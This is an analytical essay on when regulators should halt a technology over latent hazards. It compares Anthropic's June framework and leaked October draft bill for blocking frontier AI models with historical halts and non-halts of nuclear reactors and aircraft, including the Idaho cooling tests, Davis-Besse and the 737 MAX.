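Opponents can use the same formula. At a threshold of 5%, as many as 19 of every 20 halts in borderline cases would be false alarms, and a regulator with that record would soon lose public support. If the imagined loss rises to $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and almost any worrying test result would justify a halt. An official who wants to stop a company can always make the evidence nearly irrelevant by imagining a large enough loss. This is a reason to set the required evidence by statute rather than leave it to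 the official's judgment, although someone still has to decide how strict the statute should be.

### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic has answered that question in two different ways. The June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act against such a developer on any of four grounds. Three concern the quality of the evidence: the company has not completed or published the required reports, its evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the company's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation, of a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

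Under the June framework, a company that failed to produce credible evidence of safety could lose the right to release further models, even if nobody had shown that its existing ones were dangerous. Licensing similarly puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Anthropic also offered lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. They could require it to go to court for any remedy, perhaps with an exception for temporary emergency orders, which would lapse unless the court upheld them. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, leaving only the listed violations as grounds for action.

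In October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking the model, and that no other agency could suspend its development, release or internal use.

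| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Grounds for a halt | Missing or unreliable evidence, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Effect of a bad evaluation | A ground for action in itself | Evidence to which the judge owes no deference |
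| Who may evaluate | Evaluators whose qualifications the agency can question, with licensing as an option | Registered evaluators who certify themselves |

Both documents would allow the government to block a model before it had harmed anyone, so Anthropic accepts the principle that a latent hazard can justify a halt. The main change between June and October was the standard of proof. In June the company could lose by failing to show that its models were safe, but under the October draft the government must show that disaster is close.

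### The critics and the company's reply

Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department would have to build its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators had found, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, but a company's lawyers could use the omission to their advantage.

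Evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had itself warned of this "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would set standards for evaluators. The bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

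Other objections concern the powers the draft would remove. It would override several state laws on AI safety and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would require a new act of Congress. Hashim argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, though he thinks its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

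TechSpot mocked the threshold by remarking that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently be acceptable, though any threshold is open to that criticism. A more serious problem is that evaluations do not produce casualty figures. An evaluator may find that a model gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen, but the number of deaths depends on who tries it, how competent they are and how quickly doctors respond. The finding also does not show that anyone is about to try. If a judge reads "imminent" strictly, the kind of latent hazard that worries Amodei most might not meet the legal test until someone had started work on the weapon.

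*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework that left out some things the company would like to see in law. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they already can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He promised to rewrite the language on state law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which had come from California.

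The California origin is a weaker defence than it seems, because the October draft uses the definition for a different purpose. California's law uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide which dangers a developer must plan for and write about, so a high threshold reduces companies' paperwork. In the October draft, the same threshold determines what the government must prove before it can stop a model. Cimino also said that the bill would leave export controls and other national-security powers in place, which is hard to reconcile with press accounts of a ban on suspension by any other agency. Both may be accurate if an export order restricts who may use a model without formally suspending it. In that case, the draft might not have prevented the June order, which is the sort of abuse that the company says it wants to guard against.

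Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces and chemicals because those dangers are ordinary in scale, while a mistake about AI might be permanent. He adds that even workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the model should be taken down before the case is argued, and that the company should be able to get to court quickly. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, particularly through threats, but points out that officials already halted a model this way in June without any formal mechanism. His position is fairly close to the temporary emergency order that Anthropic listed among its options that month.

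The company's proposals have continued to change, and in November Amodei published further principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, and they include having evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. That would partly address another of Mowshowitz's objections to the October draft, that an evaluator chosen by a company would probably be the government's only source of information about what happens inside that company.

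### Facts that would change minds

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for useful products. But much of it is about facts, and better information could narrow that part.

One such fact is whether the first serious harm from AI is likely to be small enough to learn from. This probably varies by danger. Companies can patch a software flaw and restore a damaged network, so it may be tolerable to wait for more evidence about a model's cyber abilities. It is not tolerable to wait to see whether a model can help start an epidemic. The October draft's single standard of proof for both therefore looks like a mistake, whether or not one thinks a test result should be enough.

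The two sides also guess differently about how often a bad test result corresponds to a danger outside the laboratory. Aircraft engineers have long records of cracks to compare with later accidents, but nobody has a similar record for AI evaluations. The risk a model adds is easier to measure, by giving the same task to people with and without the model, but the results go out of date with each new generation of models. Researchers could also measure how much a halt hinders defenders, for instance by checking whether programmers fixed flaws more slowly while a model was unavailable. If the delay were negligible, AI Village's main practical objection would be much weaker.

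The hardest question to settle in advance is how officials would behave. Someone who trusts the tests but not the government will want a judge involved early and a strict list of permitted grounds, which is close to Anthropic's position in October. Someone who thinks the companies are the greater danger will want the model taken down first. A few years of even-handed decisions would do more to reconcile them than any wording of the law, but an agency can't build that record until Congress gives it the power to decide.

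## Warnings that did not stop a technology: reactor cooling tests, Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX

Congress long ago gave regulators the power to halt reactors and aircraft, but when the evidence of danger was a test or a calculation, regulators have sometimes allowed them to keep operating. Historians, auditors and congressional staff have examined the records of the cooling tests of 1970–71, the Davis-Besse reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX. Their accounts show who knew what, what officials thought they had to show, and why they allowed operation to continue. The 737 MAX is an imperfect example of a latent hazard, because the FAA made its calculation after the first crash and before the second.

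### Emergency cooling tests in Idaho

A reactor's fuel can still melt for some time after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency cooling system has to flood the core with more. In the early years of commercial nuclear power, the last line of defence was the containment building, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected to hold any radioactive material that escaped from the reactor. The AEC both promoted and regulated the industry until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. By the autumn of 1966, the AEC's experts had realised that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. According to *Containing the Atom*, a history available from the NRC, public safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling, and there was very little experimental evidence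 that it would work.

The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards was worried enough to draft a letter that August calling for a vigorous research programme. The commissioners asked the committee not to send it, partly because they feared the public would misunderstand, and the committee gave way. The AEC then cut its spending on safety research for ordinary reactors from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, because budgets were tight and it preferred to develop breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use.

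In November and December 1970, researchers at the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, an AEC contractor, ran four small-scale tests of a loss-of-coolant accident. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. To their surprise, steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. In February 1971 the company reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

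The test model represented a commercial reactor poorly. Its core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a real reactor, and it had one loop of piping where commercial plants had two to four, so the coolant had fewer ways to reach the core. But it was harder to dismiss the fact that engineers, using their standard methods for analyzing emergency cooling, had not predicted the coolant's failure to reach the model's core. One scientist who worked on the tests felt fairly sure that emergency coolant would flood a real core, but could not quantify the margin of safety. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's own account, engineers would have to revise the assumed margins downward.

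Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found that the metal tubes around the fuel might swell by more than 100% in an accident and block the flow of water. The industry's experiments had put the limit at 60%. The tubes also became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers had maintained that the tubes would survive temperatures up to 2,700°F.

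In March 1971 Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the advisory committee that his staff doubted whether they could testify "with reasonable assurance" that emergency cooling was adequate at several plants awaiting permits or licences. Price asked a task force to report within a month and wanted no public discussion before then. Its chairman, Stephen Hanauer, found that the laboratory had taken the test model apart, that there was no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting programme were due to lose their jobs. The AEC kept the problem from the congressional committee that oversaw it until two members heard about it on a visit to Idaho. On 26 May the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Some critics then called on the AEC to stop issuing licences and shut the eleven plants in operation.

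The AEC did neither. On 19 June it announced interim rules requiring manufacturers to show by calculation that the fuel tubes would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break and that no more than 1% of the tubes' metal would react with steam or water. Because of the Idaho tests, manufacturers also had to assume that a quarter to a third of the emergency coolant would bypass the core. A few plants could comply only by running at lower power. The estimated cut was 7 or 8% at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, and 2% at Indian Point II in New York and at a plant in South Carolina. Owners of the newer plants had three months to submit an analysis, while owners of reactors licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to improve their cooling systems.

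The AEC had technical reasons for letting the reactors run. Other tests of emergency cooling had turned out as predicted, and the regulatory staff already made pessimistic assumptions, such as a pipe breaking clean through. The staff took the Idaho results seriously but did not think they showed a fundamental flaw in existing designs. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, complained of people who had "taken a little bit of data and made a big thing out of it". But the NRC's history concludes that politics was the main reason the AEC issued the rules so quickly. More than fifty plant applications were under review, several parts of the country were short of generating capacity, Congress was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and President Nixon had just made breeder reactors central to his energy programme. If the AEC's main concern had been technical, it could have waited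 for more test data, or at least for its own task force to finish.

The AEC also had no estimate of how likely the accident was. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told Nixon in April 1971 that the probability was "so small it's difficult to estimate", although the task force was already at work. Anyone who wanted to shut down a running reactor therefore had no figure to challenge. They would have had to show that its cooling would fail, which was impossible without a test at close to full scale.

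The burden of proof was different for a new plant. The evidence had led only to reduced output at running reactors, but in December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point II announced that, given the uncertainties about emergency cooling and the interim rules, it did not have enough information to grant an operating licence.

By then the AEC had announced public hearings on whether to keep the interim rules, according to a court opinion on Justia. The hearings began in January 1972 and led to new requirements at the end of 1973. Litigation did not close any reactors either, since a federal court upheld the refusal to shut down or reduce the power of 20 plants, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). A general shutdown may well have been unnecessary, since the technical questions were eventually solved and the AEC could have ordered deeper cuts in power, but the AEC could not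 have known that in June 1971.

### Davis-Besse and the order that the NRC did not issue

Thirty years later the NRC came much closer to ordering a halt. Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant in Ohio that FirstEnergy owned at the time. Its reactor vessel has a steel lid six inches thick, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid to the control rods. In February 2001 workers at Oconee, a plant of similar design in South Carolina, noticed small deposits of boric acid around nine of the nozzles on one reactor. Reactors of this type carry boric acid in their cooling water, so the deposits meant a leak. During repairs the workers found cracks running nearly halfway around two of the nozzles. Such a crack could eventually break a nozzle off, and the pressure in the vessel would then eject it and let cooling water out through the hole.

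The cracks were hard to find while a reactor was running. Oconee's nozzles had leaked less than a gallon a year, too little for a plant's instruments to detect. An ultrasonic scan had also made one crack look about a third of its true length. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect all their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when Davis-Besse was due to stop for refuelling anyway.

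By November there was strong evidence against Davis-Besse, though nearly all of it came from other plants. The NRC's executive director presented it to the commissioners with a draft shutdown order (Travers, 2001, *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*). Of the thirteen plants most likely to have cracks, ten had made recent inspections, and nine of those ten had found cracks. All six of the other plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy's own inspections at Davis-Besse had covered 65 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. The company said that boric acid from other leaks had hidden the rest, and it had never inspected four of the nozzles.

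The NRC did not know that the nozzles at Davis-Besse were cracked. The draft order therefore relied on the agency's power to act against a "potentially hazardous condition", and the official who was to sign it wrote that he lacked "reasonable assurance" that the public would be adequately protected. The order would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December and stay shut until the agency was satisfied with an inspection of every nozzle. Travers told the commissioners on 21 November that the staff intended to issue the order no sooner than five working days later.

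The NRC never issued the order. At the end of the month it asked FirstEnergy what it could do to make the order unnecessary, and the next day the company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor 7°F cooler and name an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, one NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks over seven weeks. The staff valued having a dedicated operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy had meant to give the task to someone with other duties. The NRC accepted the offer within days. NIRS's *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account of the episode, quotes the staff's judgment that "sufficient information is available" to justify running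 until February.

The plant ran without incident until it shut down in February. On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Boric acid from cracked nozzles had eaten through the steel, probably over several years, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The designers had not meant the lining to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had given way and the back-up safety systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

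### What the NRC's risk estimate was worth

The NRC had estimated the risk before it accepted FirstEnergy's offer. GAO reconstructed the calculation:

Chance per year that a nozzle breaks and coolant escapes: 2 × 10⁻², or 1 in 50

Chance that such a leak damages the core: 2.7 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 370

Added risk of core damage per year: 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 18,500

FirstEnergy supplied the second figure and some of the information behind the first. The plant's baseline risk of core damage was between 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the suspect nozzles roughly doubled it. For the seven weeks in dispute, the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 200,000. (Seven weeks' share of the yearly figure is nearer 7 × 10⁻⁶, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

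Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added 10⁻⁵ or more to the yearly risk, ask for more analysis between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and accept anything lower. GAO compared these limits with the yearly figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than five times the level the NRC would generally refuse. The NRC (2004) replied that this figure was only an intermediate step in the calculation, since nobody had proposed to run the plant for a year. Averaged over the year, seven weeks of operation added about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was within the range that called for more analysis.

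The NRC was right that a short exposure is less dangerous than a long one. But its separate guideline for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum added probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the NRC's own figure was ten times that. Averaging the risk over a year would also let a plant run for a week at about fifty times the permitted yearly increase, because the other 51 weeks would dilute it. A company that asks for a short delay can therefore nearly always produce an acceptable number, and it can ask again when the delay runs out.

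The estimate's inputs were a bigger problem than the limits. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, pointed out that the NRC had left out corrosion of the lid, which was what happened. The agency had also given no margin of error, and they thought a realistic one would have been so wide that the estimate had little value. The NRC knew that French plants had found boric acid corrosion during the previous decade, but in 1994 it had concluded that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten a lid and was not a short-term concern. The NRC replied that it had believed FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid, and that leaks at the six similar plants had left only dry crystals, which do not corrode steel.

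It is unclear whether the estimate determined the NRC's decision. One official told GAO he had ignored it, while others said they had relied on it heavily. Another had wanted the shutdown because there was too little data for a good estimate. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy a written assessment until December 2002, a year after the decision.

### The dispute over cost and proof

That same month the NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, reported that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally set itself an unreasonably high burden by requiring "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. Staff had to explain why 31 December mattered more for safety than 1 January. They had no scientific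 answer, because they had chosen the date to give plants five months to prepare.

The NRC's chairman replied for the whole commission within ten days. His reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The expert staff had agreed unanimously that running until February posed no significant safety concern, and the inspection later showed that they had judged the cracks correctly. The August request had allowed plants to argue for a later date.

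Meserve also denied that the agency needed absolute proof. If the staff had accused FirstEnergy of breaking the terms of its licence, they would have had to establish that the reactor was leaking. They had planned instead to rely on a potential hazard, which did not require a known leak. Meserve had no doubt they would have issued the order if the company had failed to justify the delay. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they did not know about.

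GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the claim about money, but its view on proof was closer to the Inspector General's. It described a "Catch-22" in which the NRC wanted proof of a leak that it could obtain only by shutting the plant down. The agency had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff had used the guidance on licence changes instead. They had kept so few records that GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable. The NRC refused to write new guidance, maintaining that its rules covered the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide the rest. It added that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft order.

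Meserve was right about hindsight, since the NRC did not know about the cavity in the reactor's lid when it let the plant keep running, and a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same cavity. But the NRC had already noted in its draft order that FirstEnergy's analysis rested on assumptions that only an inspection could check. Much of the reassuring information came from FirstEnergy, which wanted to keep the reactor running, and an NRC review later found some of it inconsistent with what the reviewers had learned. The NRC's power to order a shutdown still had some effect, because FirstEnergy gave up six weeks of operation to avoid the order.

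### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the manual. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding crews what to do if the part of the tail that controls the nose began to move by itself. The agency had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft. It later explained that it wanted pilots to deal with the movement rather than try to diagnose the software.

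The warning that came next therefore followed an observable failure. What was still latent was the chance that the fault would recur in other aircraft and that their crews would not cope. In December FAA engineers estimated it with the agency's usual method for predicting accidents in a fleet, and presented the result to a review board in Seattle on the 11th. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. In simplified form, the estimate works like this:

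Crashes = aircraft × years in service × faulty activations per aircraft per year × share of crews that fail to recover

The FAA assumed that 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years and that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly. It projected more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years. It added five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board, for a total of more than 2,900. If one faulty activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15 crashes imply 1,500 faulty activations, or about one for every 96 years that an aircraft spends in service.

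The result depends heavily on how many crews recover. If one crew in ten failed, the same formula would give 150 crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would recover was far too optimistic, because in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had found the outcome "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to such a fault in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. The test is a poor basis for expecting so many crews to recover, especially as most of them had only just learned that MCAS existed, although one slow response does not establish a failure rate.

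### Why the aircraft kept flying, and what the second crash changed

The 15 crashes would happen only if nobody fixed the software, and the FAA expected Boeing to fix it by July 2019. The risk until then looked much smaller. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019, and if those flew for seven months at the FAA's implied crash rate, the chance of a crash would be about 2%. The true figure would be perhaps twice that, because the 4,800 aircraft would have entered service gradually and so flown fewer years in total. Officials could understandably accept such a risk for a few months, much as NRC officials had accepted seven weeks of risk at Davis-Besse. But if one crew in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July was at least one in five.

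Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them "to do certain things". When committee staff asked whether the FAA had decided the software changes could wait, Bahrami agreed that it had. He was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of the analysis. The agency's review in early 2019 found that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations, so the agency had no violation to act on.

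Stephen Dickson, who ran the FAA by the time of the hearings, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. That was true in that investigators took a year to finish their report. But Dickson later acknowledged in writing that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that it had decided to require a redesign even before the risk analysis was complete. The analysis confirmed that Boeing had to change the software, but the FAA did not ground the aircraft in the meantime. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them between the two crashes.

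On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Three days later the FAA grounded the type, after regulators in China and Europe had done so. Its order cited evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking that the two accidents were similar and might share a cause. The FAA already knew that MCAS was dangerous, but the second crash discredited the November directive, which the agency had counted on to keep crews safe until the new software arrived. On the FAA's own assumptions, the chance of another crash in the four months after the directive was only about 1 or 2%. Either the agency had been extremely unlucky or far more than one crew in 100 would fail to handle an MCAS malfunction.

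After the second crash, officials could also no longer call the Lion Air accident a "one-off", as Bahrami and other FAA officials had in February when they spoke to two leaders of the House committee. The Lion Air accident killed 189 people, but that had not been enough to ground the aircraft while officials had a plausible explanation and a repair on the way.

### Who had to prove what

Once a reactor or aircraft was in use, the burden of proof fell in practice on those who wanted to stop it, even though its operator or maker is formally required to keep showing that it is safe. The NRC's staff had to justify the exact date of their deadline, and the FAA treated the MAX as safe enough because it met the rules under which the agency had approved it. Only the licensing board for Indian Point II, which was deciding whether to let a plant start, could treat its own uncertainty as a sufficient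 reason to refuse.

A halt shifts the burden of proof back to the company, which must then show that its product is safe instead of asking the regulator to show that it is dangerous. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix might take about six weeks. In September 2020, a year and a half into the grounding, the MAX was still out of service. Davis-Besse needed two years of repairs and extra NRC oversight before it could restart, although its owner had been confident that it could safely run until March. Some of that time went on problems found only after the shutdown, but the shift in the burden of proof still gives companies good reason to resist even a short halt.

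Risk estimates did not force a halt, because nobody had decided in advance what would follow if they were too high. The NRC's limits applied to companies that asked to change their licences, and FirstEnergy had not asked, so a figure above the limit did not oblige the agency to act. Dickson told Congress that no number of aviation accidents is acceptable, but this does not set a level of risk at which an aircraft must be grounded. Fixing a trigger in advance would help, though officials could still argue about the inputs. If the FAA had been bound to ground any aircraft above a certain risk, the argument in December 2018 would have been over whether 99 crews in 100 could cope with the malfunction, and Boeing would have known more about that than the FAA did.

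Smaller measures also made it easier for regulators not to halt a technology. Cutting a reactor's power by a few per cent was probably a reasonable response to an ambiguous test, but running Davis-Besse 7°F cooler did almost nothing. Both measures, like the FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots, allowed regulators to say that they had acted.

Outsiders could not easily object, because they did not know about the warnings. The NRC marked its draft order as not for public disclosure, and the FAA's forecast became public only after the second crash. News of the Idaho tests, by contrast, leaked before the AEC had settled its position. The AEC's staff had been uncertain about emergency cooling since at least March 1971, but the agency ordered no change at any plant until the *Washington Post* published the story. It then issued new rules in less than four weeks.

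## Halts ordered before any serious accident

Regulators have stopped machines that had not yet failed, although they let Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX keep running. Nuclear regulators in three countries closed reactors because of a wrong calculation in 1979, forged certificates in 2013 and suspect steel in 2016, although nobody had been hurt. In November 2025, aviation regulators ordered urgent changes to about 6,000 Airbus jets after one of them briefly dived without a command from the pilots. The Airbus case is weaker evidence against the view that halts follow accidents, because it involved a near miss with injuries rather than a purely latent hazard.

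| | US reactors, 1979 | South Korean reactors, 2013 | French reactors, 2016–17 | Airbus A320 family, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Latent hazard | Latent hazard | Latent hazard | Near miss with injuries |
| Finding | A computer program understated earthquake loads on pipes | Safety cables had failed their tests but had certificates | Steel in steam generators held too much carbon | One jet pitched down by itself |
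| Who found it | The plant's engineering firm, pressed by an NRC inspector | An anonymous whistleblower, then inspectors | The operator, in checks the regulator requested | Airbus, when it analysed the flight |
| Time from finding to order | Five months from the first report, five days from the cause | Under two months | Under four months | 29 days |
| Units | 5, two of them already idle | 2 stopped, 2 kept from starting | 12, five of them under a three-month deadline | About 6,000, unless fixed in time |
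| Cost | Roughly $160 million in replacement power | Four 1,000-megawatt reactors unavailable before the summer peak | Less generating capacity in winter | Disrupted flights, and up to a few hours' work on most jets |
| Reaction | Complaints from Congress and Virginia, then Three Mile Island | Shortage warnings, a resignation and indictments | The operator sought a delay at one reactor | Airlines hurried to comply |
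| Condition for restart | Recalculate the loads and repair any weak parts | Replace the cables | Inspect the steel and prove it fit for service | Replace or modify the computer |

### What the regulators had found

The American case began when Stone and Webster, the engineering firm behind the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, found an error in its original stress calculations. The firm had been checking how valves that weighed more than their designers had assumed would affect the pipes. The plant's owner reported the error to the NRC in October 1978, withdrew the report in November, and in December declared the matter corrected. An NRC inspector kept visiting and telephoning, and on 8 March 1979 the owner explained why the firm's old computer program and its newer one gave different answers.

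An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time. The old program added the two loads with their signs, so loads of +3 and −4 came to −1, but in a real earthquake the loads may not cancel. Engineers should add the sizes of the loads, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.

Stone and Webster had also used the old program on two reactors at Surry in Virginia, one in Maine and one in New York. NRC staff spent the weekend at the firm's Boston offices, where the first new results for Beaver Valley showed pipes stressed beyond the permitted limit. On 13 March Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, gave the owner of the Surry reactors 48 hours to shut down the one that was running. The other was already closed for repairs, and Beaver Valley's owner had stopped generating power there on 9 March.

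In 2013 South Korea halted reactors over falsified safety certificates. Cables that carry signals to a reactor's control systems during an accident had failed their safety tests but were certified anyway, according to Physics Today's *South Korea shuts down reactors for falsified safety certifications* (2013). Investigators started work in April after a tip-off. On 28 May the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission closed two reactors. It also barred a third from restarting after maintenance and a fourth, newly built, from starting until the operator had replaced the cables. The commission did not think the cables posed an immediate threat to the public, according to Yonhap News' *S. Korea suspends operation of four nuclear reactors due to fake parts* (2013).

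After finding an anomaly in the steel of the pressure vessel at Flamanville, a new reactor that was not yet running, the French nuclear regulator, ASN, asked the utility EDF to look for similar steel in its working reactors. In June, ASN's *Certain EDF reactor steam generators in service could contain an anomaly* (2016) announced that parts of the steam generators at 18 reactors might contain too much carbon, which could make the steel weaker than expected. In October, ASN gave EDF three months to inspect five reactors, each of which would have to shut down for the inspection, according to ASN's *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors*. Twelve reactors eventually needed ASN's permission to restart. The last received it on 24 February 2017, according to ASN's *Anomaly in the carbon concentration of the steel*.

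The Airbus order followed a JetBlue flight on 30 October 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described a "brief and limited loss of altitude" during which the autopilot stayed engaged. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) describes a steep drop, with 15 reported injuries and a diversion to Tampa. Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls pitch and roll, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. A recent software update had introduced the weakness, according to EASA (2026). On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to install a computer without this weakness before an aircraft's first flight on the 30th. Aircraft that met the deadline could keep flying, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), so the order was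 a conditional halt like the one for the cracked 737NGs. In 2026, after a public consultation, EASA replaced the order with a version that gives airlines other ways to comply.

### Losing the proof of safety

Officials could clearly point to a broken written design limit only in South Korea, where the cables had failed a required test. The NRC had seen excessive stresses at Beaver Valley, but it inferred them at the other four reactors because the same program had produced their calculations. It decided it would be "prudent to assume" that the reactors' back-up safety systems might not survive an earthquake, as the NRC later put it. In France, EDF later satisfied ASN that all twelve reactors were fit to run. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) described a worst case in which a sudden movement of the tail could overload the Airbus's structure, but named no limit that the aircraft had exceeded.

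A better explanation for the three nuclear cases is that the company had lost its proof of safety. Each reactor had a licence, or was about to get one, partly because of a calculation, a certificate or an assumption about its steel that the regulator then learned was unreliable. The regulator did not have to show that the pipes would break or the cables would fail. At Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX, by contrast, the regulator had new evidence of danger, but the company's existing safety case was still formally valid. FirstEnergy's analysis supported running the reactor until spring, and Boeing's aircraft complied with the rules.

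Some reactors kept running after the proof of their safety was lost. In April 1979 the NRC asked every other nuclear plant whether its designers had added earthquake loads in the same way, and about two dozen had done so for at least one system. Most stayed in operation while their owners redid the calculations. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* shows that at many of them the error affected a few pipes or a single cooling loop, which explains why they were not closed. At the plants ordered to close, the error was extensive or, in Maine's case, seemed so at first. South Korea had also found forged certificates at five or more reactors in 2012. According to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*, the two worst affected went offline, while three others kept operating as workers replaced the parts, which were reportedly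 not critical to safety.

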